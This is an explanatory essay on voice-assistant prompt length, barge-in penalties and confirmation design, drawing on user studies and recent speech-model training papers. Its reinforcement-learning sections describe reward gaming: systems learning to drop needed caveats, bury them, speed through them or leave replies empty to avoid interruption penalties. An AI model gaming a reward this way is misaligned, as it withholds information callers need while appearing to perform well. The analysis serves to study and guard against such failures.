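Home voice assistants usually answer in full sentences. In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) recruited 72 people online to find out whether they would prefer shorter answers. All had used an assistant before, and their median age was 23. Each person made eight requests to an assistant in a web browser and heard each request answered in three styles, for 24 exchanges in total. The researchers excluded one person who had answered inconsistently.

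When asked how many people live in the US, the assistant answered in a full sentence ("The total size of the US population amounts to 328 million"), in keywords ("US population: 328 million"), or minimally ("328 million"). For commands, the minimal response was "Okay" or just the action itself, such as starting a song. The median response lasted 4.03 seconds for full sentences, 2.38 seconds for keywords, and 1.13 seconds for minimal responses.

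After trying all three, participants chose a favorite for each request. They had also rated how helpful and useful each response was.

| Request | Preferred full sentence | Preferred keywords | Preferred minimal | Significant differences in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 38% | 39% | 23% | None |
| Calendar | 37% | 45% | 18% | None |
| News | 48% | 39% | 13% | Full sentence above minimal |
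| US population | 20% | 46% | 34% | None |
| Timer | 39% | 37% | 24% | Full sentence above keywords, keywords above "Okay" |
| Music | 30% | 39% | 31% | None |
| Reminder | 44% | 46% | 10% | Full sentence above keywords, keywords above "Okay" |
| Background color | 21% | 35% | 44% | Both spoken styles above a silent change |

Haas and colleagues conclude that people found keyword answers more efficient than full sentences and about as useful. The measured times favor keywords, but the efficiency ratings are weaker evidence. In pairwise comparisons, only the minimal style was rated significantly more efficient than full sentences, and only for the population, music and color requests. The claim about usefulness holds for six of the eight requests, but participants found full sentences more useful than keywords for timers and reminders.

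Minimal responses did best where people could see or hear the result at once, such as a background turning blue. "Okay" is a poor answer to a request for a reminder, because the user won't find out until later whether the assistant got the time right.

Older participants tended to prefer longer answers, but the correlation was weak (0.25). Half of the participants' ages fell within a seven-year range, so the study had little data on older people. Haas and colleagues recommend letting users choose how much the assistant says. That sounds reasonable, but users may ignore the option, since very few people who tried the US WEST service switched to its short prompts.

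The study's design also favored short answers, because participants rated a response only after the assistant had identified the request correctly. They had little chance to experience what happens when a short answer hides a mistake. None of the eight answers involved a charge or a risk. The results support dropping the words that turn a fact into a sentence, such as "the total size of" and "amounts to", but they provide little evidence about how short the answers should be for a bank transfer.

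### When shorter prompts make harder calls

A system that says less in each prompt may have to ask more questions, and callers may have to choose before they know what is available. Dutton, Chu and colleagues studied this in *Amount of Information Presented in a Complex List* (2001). They had 64 shoppers recruited at a mall book round trips by phone on a prototype of AT&T's travel system, while a hidden experimenter did the speech recognition. Each task had requirements, such as arriving in Boston by 8 p.m., and the researchers counted a task as a success only if the caller picked the best outbound and return flights.

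One group heard terse descriptions that gave the airline, the number of stops and the departure time, and could ask for more. The other group also heard the flight number and arrival time. Everyone tried four arrangements of the list, which always had five flights. In three of them, the system asked whether the caller wanted to hold a flight, either after each one, after the first three or after all five. In the fourth, it presented outbound and return flights in pairs.

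The wording made little difference. On a scale where 2 meant the right amount of information and 3 meant too little, the terse group averaged 2.24 and the other group 2.06. The groups didn't differ significantly in success or in any other rating.

The timing of the question may have mattered more. Among the 30 people who heard the fuller descriptions, 90% succeeded when they heard all five flights before the question. Success was 57% when the question came after three flights, 60% when it came after each one and 83% when the flights were presented in pairs. Some callers in the three-flight version didn't realize that two more were coming, although the system had announced five.

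The gap between 90% and 57% was the only significant difference between any two arrangements, and the arrangement had no significant effect on success when the researchers analyzed both wording groups together. Many callers also took notes, which would be hard to do while driving. Still, Dutton and colleagues draw a useful distinction from the finding. A system can be terse when it asks callers for something they already know, such as a travel date, but it needs to say more when they have to choose between options they don't already know.

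Menus raise a similar problem. A popular guideline limits phone menus to five items or fewer because people supposedly can't remember more. But shorter menus need more levels to fit the same options. Commarford, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison Of Broad Versus Deep Auditory Menu Structures*, had people do email tasks on one of two phone systems with the same functions. People who used the long, shallow menus performed better and were more satisfied than those who used the short, deep ones. The difference was larger for people with low working memory capacity (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), even though the guideline should have helped them most.

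A caller can choose from a menu without memorizing it, by comparing each option with what she wants and forgetting the ones that don't fit. A menu with many levels makes her guess which branch leads to her option and remember where she has been. *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009) cites a 1997 study by Huguenard and colleagues in which offering fewer options helped at first, but people then forgot what they had heard earlier in the call.

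Advice for older callers has been stricter still. *Spoken Dialogue Interfaces for Older* (2012) describes design patterns by Zajicek that limit menus for this group to three items, and notes that the patterns are based mainly on existing guidelines and findings from cognitive psychology. Wolters and colleagues tested the idea directly with 24 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 aged 18 to 29. Each person booked nine healthcare appointments with a simulated system that offered one, two or four options at a time. When it offered one, the system asked "Would you like to see the occupational therapist?" and moved on to the next professional if the caller said no.

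| Options per prompt | Median turns, younger | Median turns, older | Older callers' recall (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | 17 | 6.2 |
| Two | 11 | 14 | 6.3 |
| Four | 9 | 12 | 6.5 |

The longer prompts made for shorter conversations. Callers booked the right professional more than 90% of the time, and the number of options had no significant effect on this, on satisfaction or on how well people remembered the appointment about five minutes later. (The researchers varied confirmations too, and the figures average over those versions.)

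Recall was close to the maximum throughout, so a small benefit from short prompts could have gone unnoticed. A hidden experimenter interpreted the answers, which removed the main advantage of yes-or-no questions, that software recognizes the answers more easily. The older participants were generally healthy and well educated. Age may not be the best predictor of performance. In a 2003 study of phone menus by Sharit and colleagues, which Wolters and colleagues cite, age no longer predicted performance once the researchers had accounted for hearing, working memory and attention. A diagram of the menu helped the older users without making the prompts longer.

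If a company split a four-item menu into yes-or-no questions, callers might also interrupt a smaller share of its prompts, even though they would have to answer more questions to get the same appointment.

### Words callers can do without

In the bank's long prompt, "You would like to send" only turns the amount and the payee into a sentence, so a designer can cut it. The customer may need to hear "please say yes" once, but not after she has answered several similar questions.

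Prompts can also leave out some facts that callers don't use. Dutton and colleagues' shoppers ranked flight numbers last among seven things they consider in choosing a flight, and the researchers recommend omitting flight numbers. They also suggest that if a caller asks where one flight stops, the system should include the stops for every flight after that. The system can then leave out stops at first and still give them to callers who care.

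Other facts matter to only a few callers, and the system may know who they are. Kotelly describes a phone service that warned everybody about charges on calls from the US to other countries, although most of its customers called only within the US and could safely have skipped the warning. The bank's caveat about late arrival applies only to a first payment to a new payee. A customer who pays the same landlord every month doesn't need to hear it, but the customer paying Hill Street Rentals for the first time does, even if she uses the system often.

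Such cuts need information about the caller or the transaction, which a barge-in rate doesn't supply.

### Why satisfaction and accuracy can disagree

Heins and colleagues compared prompt lengths in earlier prototypes of the call-blocking service. Users made fewer errors and behaved more consistently with longer prompts that explained more, but they rated those prompts lower. The researchers report no figures for this, and all their tests lasted a single session. People who use a service every week might also make few errors with short prompts, in which case the ratings would be a better guide.

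Newcomers' ratings probably don't match their errors because people notice how long a prompt is but may never discover the mistakes a missing word caused. Dutton and colleagues' shoppers rated their satisfaction, the ease of use and the speed about the same for every arrangement of the flights, even where success ranged from 57% to 90%. The researchers asked the last 17 people in the fuller-wording group about the versions, and 12 had noticed a difference. Five of the 12 named the paired flights as the worst, although that version had the second-highest success rate. Nobody named the three-flight version as the worst, although it had the lowest success rate. A caller who books the best of three flights has no reason to be unhappy if she doesn't know there were two more.

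Hidden errors are only part of the explanation. SpeechActs users could hear when the system misunderstood them, yet some of those with the most recognition errors gave it the best reviews. Yankelovich and colleagues attributed this to people's different expectations of a conversation. Someone who expects little from a talking computer may be delighted when it works at all.

A satisfaction score is weak evidence that shortening a prompt did no harm. A survey at the end of the call would probably count the bank's customer as satisfied if she had heard only "Done, your transfer is on its way". To find the extra $35, the bank would have to compare what she asked for with what it sent.

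## How a penalty on interruptions can remove needed content

Some voice systems learn what to say through reinforcement learning. They try out replies, each reply gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. An interruption penalty lowers the reward whenever a caller interrupts. This can train a system to leave out a caveat even when the caveat helps callers more than the extra interruptions harm them.

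### The reward for one more sentence

Suppose a bank sets the reward for each reply to

R = S − p · B,

where S is the success that the call log records, B is 1 if the caller barges in and 0 if she doesn't, and p is the penalty. S falls if the log later shows that something went wrong, such as a late payment. Harm that never reaches the log leaves S unchanged.

Suppose also that a caller who is still listening is equally likely to interrupt at any moment, at a rate of h per second. The chance that she lets a reply of L seconds finish is then exp(−hL), so the chance that she interrupts it is 1 − exp(−hL). Adding a sentence of d seconds raises that chance by

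exp(−hL) − exp(−h(L + d)).

Multiplying this by p gives the cost of the sentence.

The sentence earns credit only if the caller hears it and the benefit shows up in the log. Let v be its average value per call if every caller heard it, and r the share of that value that the log records. If the sentence comes last, the caller hears all of it with probability exp(−h(L + d)). Adding it therefore raises the reward when

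r · v · exp(−h(L + d)) > p · [exp(−hL) − exp(−h(L + d))].

Dividing both sides by exp(−h(L + d)) leaves

r · v > p · (exp(hd) − 1).

The length of the original answer does not affect whether the score favors removing the caveat, because a longer answer reduces the number of callers who hear the caveat and the number who could interrupt it by the same proportion. Removal is more likely to be favored when the caveat is long, the penalty is large, or the log misses most of the caveat's benefit.

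### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose h is 0.03 per second, the answer lasts 10 seconds, the caveat lasts 5 seconds and the penalty is 1. Without the caveat, callers interrupt 26% of the time, close to the upper figure that Lee and colleagues cite. Suppose also that in one of every 200 calls, hearing the caveat would prevent a harm as bad as 50 interruptions. The caveat's value is then 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 per call.

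| | No caveat | Caveat last | Caveat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of interruption | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cost of the extra interruptions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the caller hears the whole caveat | 0 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Value to callers | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Change in reward if the log shows every harm | 0 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Change in reward if the log shows a tenth of harms | 0 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

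If the log recorded every harm, the reward would favor keeping the caveat, preferably at the start. If it records only a tenth of them, the caveat adds 0.016 to the reward at the end of the reply or 0.022 at the start. Both are well below the 0.10 lost to interruptions, so training removes the caveat. Training would keep it at the end only if the log caught at least 65% of the harms, or at the start only if the log caught at least 48%. Alternatively, the bank could keep the poor log and cut the penalty to below about 0.15, which would preserve the caveat even at the end.

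Over 1,000 calls, dropping the caveat from the end of the reply avoids about 103 interruptions but allows about three more harms. On the bank's scale, those harms are as bad as 160 interruptions. Over those calls, the log records an average of a third of one harm.

The penalty also does some good. With the same h, callers would interrupt the bank's 94-word transfer prompt 65% of the time, the 22-word version 22% of the time, and "Done, your transfer is on its way" 8% of the time. Cutting the prompt from 94 words to 22 reduces the expected penalty by 0.43 and removes only padding. Cutting it again to the shortest version reduces the penalty by another 0.14 but removes the needed content. A team tracking the reward would see a large improvement and then a smaller one, but the chart wouldn't show that the second came from removing content callers need.

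### When the rate of interruption isn't constant

Treating h as constant is a simplification. It probably suits false barge-ins best, since a cough or a television can set off the detector at any second. Callers who interrupt on purpose often wait for a particular word or answer. *Human and LLM-Based Voice Assistant Interaction* (2024) reports that people often cut in "as soon as they heard the answer they were looking for", much as callers to the US WEST service did after hearing their keyword.

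Suppose the interruption rate jumps from 0.03 to 0.2 per second once the caller has her answer. Only 27% of callers now hear all of a caveat that comes last, so it is worth 0.07, and it raises the chance of an interruption by 0.47. Even with a perfect log, leaving the caveat out would be better than putting it last. If the caveat comes first, the earlier figures still hold, because the caller is waiting for the answer throughout. With a perfect log, the best reply would therefore start with the caveat.

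But a caveat at the start delays the answer. At the constant rate, the share of callers who hear the whole answer falls from 74% to 64%. If the bank records a success, worth 1, only when the caller hears the whole answer, this delay subtracts a further 0.10. The caveat then subtracts about 0.21 in total and adds 0.22, so its net benefit is only about 0.01 even if the log misses nothing.

### Ways to be interrupted less

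Omitting the caveat is the simplest way for a system to lower its interruption score, but some other ways leave the caveat in the script.

A system penalized for interruptions can move the caveat to the end of the prompt. If callers interrupt at a constant rate, this wouldn't change the number of interruptions, but the system may count fewer of them. A caller who has her answer may hang up during the caveat, which doesn't count as a barge-in. If the system pauses before the caveat, she may start her next request in the gap. The system then logs an ordinary turn, although she never heard the caveat. Moving the caveat can also reduce interruptions when callers grow impatient waiting for the answer.

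Faster speech shortens the time in which a caller can interrupt. At double speed, the five-second caveat takes 2.5 seconds and adds 0.05 instead of 0.10 to the chance of an interruption. A log would record that the system delivered the full text. But doubling a rate of 160 words per minute gives 320, and listeners follow speech well only up to about 275, so the caller may not follow it well, and neither S nor B measures understanding.

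A system can also give the caveat only when asked. A two-second offer to explain the timing adds about 0.04 to the chance of an interruption, and if the caller says yes, her reply counts as an answer rather than a barge-in. This can work well if the offer includes the risk, as in "Your rent may arrive late. Shall I explain?", which already contains most of the caveat. A caller who hears only "Would you like more details?" doesn't learn that she has a reason to say yes.

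These replies can emerge without any plan to withhold information from callers. If the system happens to produce one during training and it scores slightly better, training makes such replies more common.

### Why unheard speech leaves no evidence

The log records an interruption within a second or so, along with the sentence that was playing. The value of a caveat is much harder to see. If the bank's customer hears that her rent may arrive late and arranges another payment, the log doesn't show the late fee she avoided. If she talks over the caveat and the rent is late, the bank may not know, because her call still ended with a completed transfer.

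Rare harms are also difficult to detect by comparing replies. In the worked example, 1,000 calls with the caveat at the end would produce about 362 interruptions, and 1,000 calls without it would produce about 259, which is an obvious difference. The expected number of logged harms is 0.18 with the caveat and 0.5 without. In about half of such comparisons, neither group would have a logged harm, so the caveat would seem to prevent no harm. Once training has made the caveat rare, few calls include it, which leaves little data to correct this impression.

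*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), on Amazon's Alexa, notes that the assistant cannot ask for feedback after a barge-in or an early exit, which biases survey answers toward satisfied users. A company that surveys callers this way would also not hear from those who cut the caveat off.

### Barge-in counts in an older evaluation

Researchers counted interruptions long before they trained speech models on them. In *What Can I Say?*, Walker, Fromer and colleagues (1998) compared two versions of ELVIS, a phone system for email. One told users at each step what they could say. The other let them give a whole command at once and didn't volunteer instructions. In the main experiment, 36 users each used one version for three tasks.

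The average number of barge-ins per conversation rose from 3.55 in the first task to 7.33 in the third with the guided version, but fell from 4.17 to 2.60 with the flexible version. Conversations with the guided version were longer by the third task, but its users still interrupted about twice as often per minute. Over all three tasks, the guided version also scored higher on the satisfaction survey, at 26.6 compared with 23.7 for the flexible one.

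Walker and colleagues suggest that users of the guided version interrupted more because they were learning what to say, while users of the other version may have lost confidence. A penalty on each interruption would have favored the other version, which people liked less.

The researchers then used regression to find which measures predicted satisfaction. The formula they arrived at was

satisfaction = 0.21 × perceived task completion + 0.47 × speech recognition − 0.15 × elapsed time,

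with every measure on a common scale. It explained 38% of the variation, and barge-ins don't appear in it. If a company set its interruption penalty from data like these, the penalty might be close to zero. The formula does contain a small cost for time, though, which could also count against a caveat. The effect of time was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

### Barge-in as a label for dissatisfaction

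Smart speaker researchers have viewed interruption less favorably. The Alexa paper on satisfaction calls barge-in and early termination "strong indicators of negative user experience". *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), also from Amazon Alexa, lists barge-in among the signs that a user is dissatisfied, along with abandoning the conversation, showing frustration, rephrasing the request and starting the next turn with "no" or "I said".

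They used such signs to correct how Alexa interprets requests. Suppose a user asks for a song, interrupts when the wrong one plays, rephrases the request and gets the right one. The framework marks the first turn as a defect and treats the second turn's interpretation as correct for both. A model learns from many such pairs to pick better interpretations for other failed requests, and these become new training data. A filter keeps only failures that the language-understanding model should be able to learn to avoid. In a side-by-side check of 2,000 requests, the updated system chose a better interpretation than the old one in 367 cases and a worse one in 196.

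This training rewarded understanding the request correctly. It didn't change the wording of the answers, so a shorter reply would not have been rewarded. But the same label could do harm if a company used it to score the answers themselves. A barge-in on a correct answer with a long caveat would then count as a defect, and the company would in effect be penalizing interruptions.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that implicit feedback is noisy, and they don't specify how their detector weighs a barge-in against the other signs.

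### Rewards for turn-taking

Since 2025, several groups have trained full-duplex models directly on conversational timing. Much of this work starts from Moshi, an open-source model from the French laboratory Kyutai, or from PersonaPlex, which adds control over the model's voice and role.

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) used live conversations between the public and Moshi. An AI judge looked for poor replies, and the researchers trained the model to prefer an improved version of each. Three papers from 2026 applied reinforcement learning with explicit timing rewards: *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues), *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues) and *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues). *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*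 (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge built to supply such rewards.

| Work | Timing that earns a better score | Check on content |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Waiting until the user has finished, then answering without a long silence | AI judge of helpfulness, safety, accuracy and other qualities |
| Hsiao and colleagues | Starting within a second of the end of the user's speech, and overlapping with the user for no more than a second | None in the reward |
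| Ohashi and colleagues | Staying silent during the user's pauses, murmuring at suitable moments, and replying promptly after a turn or an interruption | AI judge of relevance and naturalness |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Responding, yielding, waiting and continuing at the right times, plus keeping an answer going | AI judge of the transcript |
| Chen and colleagues | Handling turns acceptably | AI judge of relevance and coherence; a reply must pass on both timing and content |

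In these papers, "interruption" often means that the model talks over the user. *HiPLEX* (2026), for example, deducts a point if the model speaks for a second or more while the user is pausing, and up to half a point depending on how much of the pause it fills. When the user interrupts, the model is usually rewarded for handling it well. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) rewards a model for stopping within two seconds of a real interruption and for continuing to talk through a backchannel. Users could interrupt such a model in every reply without lowering its score, as long as it stopped each time.

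The formula used by Hsiao and colleagues comes closer to a penalty on barge-ins. It multiplies the share of the model's utterances that overlap with the user's speech for at most a second by the share that start promptly. The overlap part doesn't depend on who started talking first, so if a user barges in and the model takes 1.5 seconds to stop, that utterance counts against the model. The model could avoid this by stopping sooner or by saying less, because a short utterance gives the user less time to talk over it. The paper doesn't report whether any of its models learned to say less.

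### What timing rewards did to content

In some of these experiments, the content did get worse. Hsiao and colleagues first used a standard training method, in which the timing reward could change any word the model chose. The model's replies after an interruption became repetitive and often irrelevant. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog that was good at tracking. GPT-4o's average rating of these replies fell from 3.89 for the original model to 3.25 after training.

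ASPIRin, the researchers' own method, adjusts only the choice between speaking and staying silent at each moment. With it, the rating recovered to 3.73, and the share of repeated two-word phrases was less than half that of the standard method. This protects the model's wording, but it may not protect a caveat at the end of a reply, because whether to say one more sentence is partly a choice between speaking and staying silent.

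An AI judge of content helps. When Ohashi and colleagues removed theirs, the rating of replies after an interruption fell from 3.58 to 3.05, and the model also followed instructions less well. But their judge scored relevance and naturalness, and "Done, your transfer is on its way" is both relevant and natural. Chen and colleagues' judge might pass it too, since it is coherent and suits the request. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a system instruction for a judge of conversational rhythm to consider timing, "not answer quality", so a missing caveat shouldn't affect that judge's verdict.

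The choice of training conversations can also make content worse. PersonaPlex's task score on safety tests fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after Ohashi and colleagues trained it on casual phone calls, but barely changed, at 3.28, after training on a more varied set. The researchers think the cooperative tone of the phone calls may have overwritten some of the model's caution. Both versions were trained with the same timing rewards, so the rewards alone would not explain the drop.

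Tyagi and colleagues provide the nearest parallel to the invented bank. They found that a model could earn credit for yielding to an interruption by never speaking, so they gave credit only if the model had been talking when the user cut in. In a separate test, a model trained only to respond promptly left 25 of 96 replies empty. Models trained only on the quality of the text or the audio left 41 to 47 empty, so the problem isn't specific to rewards for timing. Training with all the rewards combined reduced the number to four.

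Further training on the combined timing rewards made the model better at stopping when interrupted but worse at finishing what it had to say. The reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.45 to 0.79, while the time the model kept talking after a user's murmur fell from 3.2 seconds to 2.0. The researchers selected a version that kept talking for the full 3.2 seconds. With an extra reward for sustained speech, its utterances in everyday tasks averaged 23.0 words, slightly more than the 22.1 before reinforcement learning.

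Training on live conversations can lengthen replies. When Wu and colleagues trained Moshi this way, the number of words it said before a substantial pause rose from 20.8 to 51.4, and its safety scores rose from 70.9 to 77.8. Most of the timing problems in the original data were silences in which the model should have answered, so the training pushed it to talk more.

None of these experiments penalized a system each time a caller interrupted and then counted the caveats it dropped. No published study seems to have done this, although older research on learning dialogue systems or a company's internal tests may have. The link from an interruption penalty to lost caveats is therefore an inference. The arithmetic shows that the reward can favor omission, and the experiments show that speech models learn unintended ways to earn timing rewards. How often a real system would drop a caveat for this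 reason is unknown.

### The case for a reward that counts later outcomes

A defender of interruption penalties could reply that the bank's mistake is logging too little. If S included repeat calls, complaints and reversed payments, r would rise. In the example, the caveat would stay even at the end of the reply if r were above 65%. The penalty would then remove padding, as intended, because padding prevents no complaints.

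Scoring a reply by what happens afterward is feasible. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) did this for text chat, using signals such as whether the person wrote back and how long their message was. The paper calls these "coarse proxy" metrics, and they cover only the same conversation. A bank could also use later calls, because it knows who made each transfer and can see whether that person calls about it again that week.

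Training methods also tend to limit large changes in behavior. Ohashi and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues both include a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting version. If that version reliably gave the caveat, the penalty would discourage dropping it, though a large enough reduction in interruptions could still outweigh the penalty.

This argument is good when the company hears about the harm. A customer who finds an unexpected $12 fee on her statement may well call to complain, and a customer who sent $35 too much has a strong reason to. With enough calls, the reward could then reflect the value of mentioning the fee and the amount. The late rent is a harder case because the landlord charges the late fee, the bank's records show a transfer that went through, and a customer who never heard the caveat may not realize that the bank could have warned her.

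## Confirmations and the errors they catch

A confirmation gives the bank's customer a chance to catch the extra $35 before the money reaches her landlord, instead of complaining afterward. It doesn't have to be a separate question.

### Three ways to treat a doubtful detail

Suppose the customer says "four hundred and fifteen" and the system misrecognizes it as "four hundred and fifty". The system still needs the customer's choice of account.

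| Form | What the system says next | If the caller doesn't mention the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Four hundred and fifty dollars. Is that right?" | It asks again |
| Implicit confirmation | "Which account should the four hundred and fifty dollars come from?" | It keeps the amount |
| No confirmation | "Which account should it come from?" | It keeps the amount |

An explicit confirmation is a question the caller must answer before the system continues. An implicit confirmation repeats the detail in the system's next sentence and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong.

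The explicit question can fail if the caller interrupts. If she says "yes" after "four hundred", the system has her consent to an amount she hasn't heard in full. If she says "from checking", the system has to infer whether she means yes. If she has stopped listening and says nothing, no money moves and she loses only a little time.

With the implicit version, she can answer "checking" as soon as she hears "which account", before the system reaches the amount. Putting the amount first, as in "Four hundred and fifty dollars, from which account?", makes this less likely. If she is only half listening, she may answer the question without correcting the error. Even if she notices the error, she has to ignore the question and correct a detail that the system didn't ask her to confirm.

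Without a confirmation, it makes no difference how closely she listens, because she hears nothing she could correct.

### The SpeechActs rule

In a study by Yankelovich and colleagues, SpeechActs took the right action for only 52% of what the women said and 68.5% of what the men said. Some errors could be serious. If a user asked for the weather in "Kuai" and the system recognized this as "Good-bye", it would hang up. But checking every request would be tedious, since asking "Did you say 'what do I have today'?" can take longer than giving the answer.

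Their rule depends on what a command does. The system confirms requests for information implicitly, so it answers a question about today's calendar with "Today, at 10:00, you have a meeting with..." It explicitly confirms commands that would destroy data or start future events, such as faxing a 500-page message. A wrong stock quote wastes a few seconds, but sending a confidential message to the wrong person could have serious consequences.

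Explicit questions didn't work as planned. Before sending an email, an early version said, "Your message is being sent to Matt Marx. Okay?" and accepted only "yes", "no" and a few synonyms. Few users answered directly. Many went on to their next command, such as "Read the next message." Others, who had never said "send", repeated their real command instead of saying "no".

The researchers removed as many confirmation questions as they could. Where they kept one, they let users say "yes" or "no" before a command, and chose a sensible default for users who gave only a command. After "Did you say to hang up?", for example, any other valid command counted as "no". Where they needed a definite answer, they listed the choices in the prompt, as in "Say cancel, send, or review."

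Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* gives designers similar advice but also considers the system's confidence. It recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm, and explicit confirmation when confidence is low, the system can't undo the action, or business rules require it, for instance before a payment.

### What callers do with a wrong detail

An implicit confirmation works only if callers object to mistakes, and studies differ on how often they do. *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) analyzed calls by 20 people to two Dutch train timetable systems. One system mostly used implicit confirmations, such as "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", while the other used explicit ones, such as "Do you want to go to Swalmen?"

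When an explicit question contained an error, 57% of callers' replies included "no", 6% included "yes" and the rest included neither. When an implicit question contained an error, only 15% of replies included "no", but 92% corrected the detail in some way. A system that waits for the word "no" would miss many of these corrections. After an explicit question, it would be better to treat any reply without "yes" as a sign of an error, which would have caught 94% of the errors.

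The 92% is probably too high an estimate of the share of errors callers catch. It comes from only 29 faulty implicit questions, and the researchers left out cases in which a caller accepted a wrong detail.

In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) found the opposite pattern in a Swedish system that guided 16 people through a virtual city. When the system repeated a wrong detail, users left it uncorrected 82% of the time. When it asked about a correct detail, they failed to confirm it 33% of the time. Skantze suggests that many users didn't recognize what the system was doing, because it used fragments such as "Red?" without much intonation. The full questions on the Dutch lines were probably easier to recognize as checks.

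*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) compares the two kinds of confirmation more directly, using a room-booking system. About 30% of the details were wrong before either kind of confirmation. Bohus then measured how often, after the user replied, the system would still misjudge whether a detail was right.

| Confirmation | Before the reply | After, with the system's original rule | After, with an exact transcript of the reply | After, with a trained model |
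|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 30.8% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Implicit | 30.3% | 26.1% | 18.3% | 14.0% |

The transcript column gives results for a simple rule that kept the detail unless the user said no or gave a different value. Even with perfect recognition, the rule removed about 87% of the mistakes after explicit confirmations but only 40% after implicit ones. Users didn't always correct the system right away, and some corrections, such as "I need a different time", didn't give a new value. The trained model did better after implicit confirmations partly because it used other evidence, including which details the system often got wrong.

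### When a question is worth asking

The SpeechActs rule is a shortcut for a calculation. A confirmation is worth its time when

e · s · C > q,

where e is the probability that a detail is wrong, s is the share of those errors that the confirmation catches, C is the cost of an error and q is the cost of asking.

Suppose that 5% of details are wrong, and that a confirmation question takes 3 seconds and catches 80% of the errors. On average, each question then saves 4% of the time lost to an uncaught error.

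| Command | Cost of an error | Average saving from asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 2 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Make a payment | 1,800 seconds | 72 seconds | 3 seconds |

With these invented numbers, asking is worthwhile if an error wastes more than 75 seconds. The question about the lamp would waste time even if the system chose the wrong lamp every time. The question about the payment would be worthwhile even if the system got only one payment in 480 wrong.

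The same formula can help a designer choose the form of confirmation. Suppose that an implicit confirmation adds 1 second and an explicit one adds 3, and that they catch 40% and 87% of errors respectively, as Bohus's transcripts suggest. At a 5% error rate, implicit confirmation is worth using when an error wastes more than about 50 seconds. An explicit question is worth the extra 2 seconds when an error wastes more than about 85 seconds, so implicit confirmation is the best choice only in the fairly narrow range between those two figures.

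Skantze used real conversations to estimate how many syllables each kind of misunderstanding added, because the total number of syllables in a conversation predicted users' satisfaction better than any other measure. A misunderstood destination added about 262 syllables, since the user might walk to the wrong place before noticing. A misunderstood landmark added at most 97. By these estimates, the system should accept a statement about a landmark, such as "I can see a mailbox", without comment if it is more than about 83% sure, but it should ask about a destination unless it is at least 96% sure.

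Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar threshold for AI voice agents that can take actions. If a question always settles the matter, the agent should act without asking only when

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C),

where p is the probability that the action is what an authorized user wanted, κ is the effort of answering, G is the gain from a correct action and C is the cost of a wrong one. With G at 1 and κ at 0.3, the agent needs to be 85% sure if C is 1 and 97% sure if C is 10. The same evidence could therefore be enough for reading out the weather but not for placing an order. If questions often fail, the threshold falls, because asking achieves less.

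Asking can also annoy callers. In a user study of questions about unfamiliar words, Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) found in *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* that repeating the same type of question annoyed people even when its content was correct. A bank that confirms every trivial detail may teach its customers to say "yes" without listening, which would lower s for the payment.

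### Longer calls that succeed more often

The formula counts the time that errors waste, but a company may see only the time that questions take. In *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian train timetable line in 1993, and each participant called both. The explicit version asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The implicit version put the cities into its next question: "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?"

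| Callers | Version | Successful calls | Average turns | Average time | Time per successful call (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newcomers | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 6 min 46 s |
| 20 newcomers | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 32 s |
| 15 staff members | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 5 min 20 s |
| 15 staff members | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 35 s |

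The implicit version shortened newcomers' calls by more than a third. But if newcomers had kept trying until they succeeded, with the same chance of success each time, it would have saved them only 14 seconds. On the same assumption, staff would have saved about a third of their time. The system understood more of what staff said, so there were fewer errors to catch.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap in success came from the confirmations, because the versions differed in other ways too. The explicit one also answered questions about fares and sleeping cars, which made calls longer, and it was better at using context to interpret replies. The implicit one told callers to contact a human operator after three failed requests to repeat something.

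### Home assistants and their brief modes

Before their experiment on short answers, Haas and colleagues examined how Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant replied to eight common requests. The assistants usually repeated much of the request. All three said the number of minutes when they set a timer, and Alexa and Google Assistant named the city in a weather report. The researchers point out that this repetition lets users notice and correct errors. For example, someone who asks for fifteen minutes and hears "Fifty minutes, starting now" can fix the timer right away.

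However, when the assistants set a reminder, they repeated the day and time but not what the reminder was for. Someone who asked for a reminder to pay the rent would learn that it was set for nine o'clock, but not whether the assistant had understood "rent".

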